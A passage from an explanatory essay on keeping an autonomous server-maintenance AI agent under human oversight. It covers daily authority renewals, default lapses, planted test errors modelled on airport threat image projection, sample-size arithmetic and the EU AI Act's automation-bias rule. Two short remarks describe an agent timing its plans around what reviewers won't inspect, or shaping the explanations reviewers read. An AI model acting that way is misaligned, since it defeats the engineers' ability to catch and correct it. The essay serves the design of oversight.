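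|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 15 | 88.8% |
| 16 | 90% |

The classifier in the same experiment caught 89%, so matching it would take 16 people. At five minutes each, they would together spend 80 minutes a day on one renewal. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the engineers' checks are independent. If a second engineer added only half as much as an independent check would, as the second nurse did, two engineers would catch about 19%.

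Improving one reviewer's detection rate is much more effective than adding reviewers. Raising it from 13.6% to 50% would help about as much as adding four reviewers at the original rate. The 13.6% comes from paid testers who were shown shell commands. It may not apply to engineers answering two clear questions about their own servers, so the company would have to measure its own rate.

### Lapse as the default

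In all these versions, as with the first prompt, the agent keeps working until somebody answers. Engineers could ignore the renewal for months without consequences, as the Bedford pilots did with their control checks. In the last version, silence counts as "no". Unless both approvals arrive within two hours of the handover, the agent finishes or reverses its current task and makes no further changes, but the servers keep running.

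Stopping the program is not enough to make an agent's authority lapse. Zhu and Cai distinguish an agent's lasting authority from its memory and from tasks it can resume later. The server agent may still have working passwords or deletions scheduled for midnight, and these need to lapse too. The company should test the lapse, because the Gulfstream's throttle interlock worked on paper but not in the aircraft. The company could let the authority lapse on purpose once a month, at a quiet hour, and confirm that the agent makes no changes afterward.

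The threat of a lapse gives people a strong reason to respond, and the easiest response is "yes". An engineer who refuses may hold up security updates and have to explain the delay, while one who approves usually hears no more about it. If lapses are disruptive, someone will eventually write a script that approves automatically. Many Claude Code users did something similar when they wrote rules broad enough to allow almost anything.

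The engineers therefore need an easy way to express doubt. They could have a third option that renews the agent for two hours, or limits it to reversible changes, while they investigate. The company could also track how often they use this option. If nobody chooses it for a year, either the agent has been faultless or the engineers have stopped checking, and the company can't tell which from the renewal records alone.

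### Planted test items at airports

To find out, the company could plant errors. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. The security screener presses a button when something looks suspicious, and the machine immediately shows whether it added an image. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the image, and otherwise staff inspect the bag further.

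Airports typically project fake threat images into the X-rays of 1% to 4% of bags. This measures how well screeners look, and it also means they see threats more often, which should help them find real ones. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of four years of results from one European airport, with about 1.2 million projected images and 728 screeners.

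The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Across 1,184 of these tests, screeners caught the item in 79%. Screeners who did better on projected images also did better on the covert tests. A screener whose projected-image score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of finding the real item.

The scores still overstated how well screeners detected real items, because screeners caught a larger share of the projected images. An earlier study at an international airport had found that about a third of such images looked unrealistic. The average score also rose over the four years. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. They advise airports to replace easy images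 when the average score approaches 90%.

### Planting errors in the renewal

On some days, the server company could plant an obvious error in the renewal form, such as a grant of access to the payroll database that nobody requested. If an engineer objected, the software would reveal the test. If the engineer approved, it would cancel the approval and show what the engineer had missed. In either case, it would then remove the false entry and restart the renewal, because the agent's authority should never rest on a form with a planted error.

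The company can't add false entries if the engineers read from a log that nobody there can edit. Instead, a colleague could carry out a real but harmless action through the agent's account, such as giving an empty test account access to an empty folder. This takes more work, but it is closer to an airport's covert test and would also show whether the engineers open the log at all.

The company should also record unnecessary refusals, since an engineer who objected to everything would catch every planted error. Buser and colleagues had no usable count of false alarms, so they could not tell whether screeners with high scores were more skilled or just raised more alarms.

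Planted items can become routine too. Engineers may learn what the company's fakes look like and search for those. They may relax once they have found the day's test, just as screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe when the machine reports no projected image. If almost every error they meet is a test, they may also treat a real one as another test.

Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the results to judge performance. People who know they will be judged on a score tend to work towards it. The agent shouldn't have access to the results either because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, an agent that can predict what a reviewer is unlikely to inspect could choose its plans or timing accordingly.

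### How many planted items it takes

Suppose the company wants to know whether an engineer catches 90% of planted errors or only 50%. With five errors and a pass mark of four, the calculation is:

- The 90% checker catches all five with probability 0.9^5 = 59% and exactly four with probability 5 × 0.9^4 × 0.1 = 33%. This engineer passes 92% of the time.
- The 50% checker passes with probability (1 + 5) × 0.5^5 = 19%.

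Nearly one poor checker in five would pass, so five errors are too few. The same calculation for longer tests gives:

| Planted errors | Pass mark | 90% checker fails | 50% checker passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 8.1% | 18.8% |
| 10 | 8 | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| 13 | 10 | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| 20 | 15 | 1.1% | 2.1% |

Thirteen planted errors is the smallest number that keeps the chance of each mistake below 5%. Smaller differences require far more, and the company would need about 130 to distinguish a checker that catches 90% of errors from one that catches 80% with the same confidence.

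The airport figures are similar in size. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 if the images were hard enough. At that reliability, 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners and the rest is chance. The researchers recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for a screener. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average.

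Screeners at that airport saw an average of 345 projected images every six months because they look at so many bags. The server agent has one renewal a day. If the company planted an error in 2.9% of renewals, the airport's rate, an engineer who attended every renewal would take about 15 months to see 13 planted errors. At one in ten, that engineer would take 130 days, and one who attended half the renewals would take 260. The company would get an answer sooner by pooling the whole team's results, but these would show only whether the procedure works, not which engineers to worry about.

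This assumes that the planted errors are equally difficult and that an engineer's attention stays constant. Neither is likely, so 13 is best read as a minimum.

### Where a server agent differs from a flap

The analogy with cockpit checklists is weakest over what counts as a right answer. At Madrid, the crew had worked out beforehand that the flaps should be at 11 degrees. Any qualified pilot would have agreed, and the lever and gauge could show whether the flaps were set correctly. An agent's actions often have no equivalent correct setting. Suppose the server agent moves a customer database to cheaper machines overnight, which saves money but slows down some reports. A reviewer can use the log to confirm the move, but not to determine whether it was the right decision. Mitchell and colleagues note that AI systems' open-ended output often has no single correct answer to check against.

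The company can give some of these questions known correct answers by writing limits, such as a maximum number of accounts or a ban on deleting anything without a backup. Software can check these limits. The engineers are left mostly with items that nobody could specify in advance, which are the ones cockpit formats suit least.

Planted errors have the same limitation, because the company can only plant something it already knows to be wrong. An engineer who catches 90% of the fake access grants may do much worse at catching plausible decisions that turn out to be mistakes.

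One way around this is to ask about the conditions for trusting the agent rather than about its individual decisions. Zhu and Cai argue that people should widen what an agent may do only where they have evidence about matters such as the limits on its authority, failure detection and safe recovery. "Did last night's backup restore correctly?" and "Did the agent stop when we last told it to?" both have definite answers. Good answers would show that the company could probably undo a bad decision, though not that the agent's decisions were wise.

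The two checks also differ in timing. A crew sets the flaps shortly before takeoff, and the check covers the few minutes in which a wrong setting is most dangerous. The engineers review the agent's conduct from the previous day and then authorise it for another 24 hours. If the agent deletes the wrong database an hour after the handover, its authority remains valid for the rest of the day, so a renewal cannot replace software that blocks dangerous actions as they happen.

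There is also no good way to calculate how often to renew. Researchers estimate how long a task an agent can complete, measured by the time a person would need for it, but Zhu and Cai caution that this is not how long an agent can safely go unattended. A shorter interval would limit the damage from any one bad approval, but it would also bring back the repetition that makes people less attentive.

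Finally, unlike a flap, an agent might respond to the way engineers check it if its developers train it on people's approvals. The agent may also write the explanations that the engineers read.

### The EU's provision on automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables human overseers to stay alert to "automatically relying or over-relying" on the systems' output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias, and it is the same habit that makes renewals reflexive.

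The obligation does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, and the National Law Review reports that it moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. That group includes AI used in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for some other high-risk systems.

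Even then, the server agent might not be covered. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. An agent that maintains an online shop's servers could well fall outside Article 14, while a similar one in critical infrastructure might fall within it. They also consider the Act's approach to oversight a poor fit for systems designed to work largely on their own.

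Awareness is a modest requirement. Spanair had taught its crews about expectation bias by name before the Madrid accident. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider could satisfy the Act's wording with a warning in the manual and still ship a bare "Continue? Yes/No" prompt.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act requires two people to verify each identification separately before anyone acts on it. The guide *EU AI Act human oversight* describes this as the only place where the Act prescribes a number of people, and notes exceptions for some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The hospital policy that Westbrook described also required two separate checks, but nurses did about 1% of them separately.
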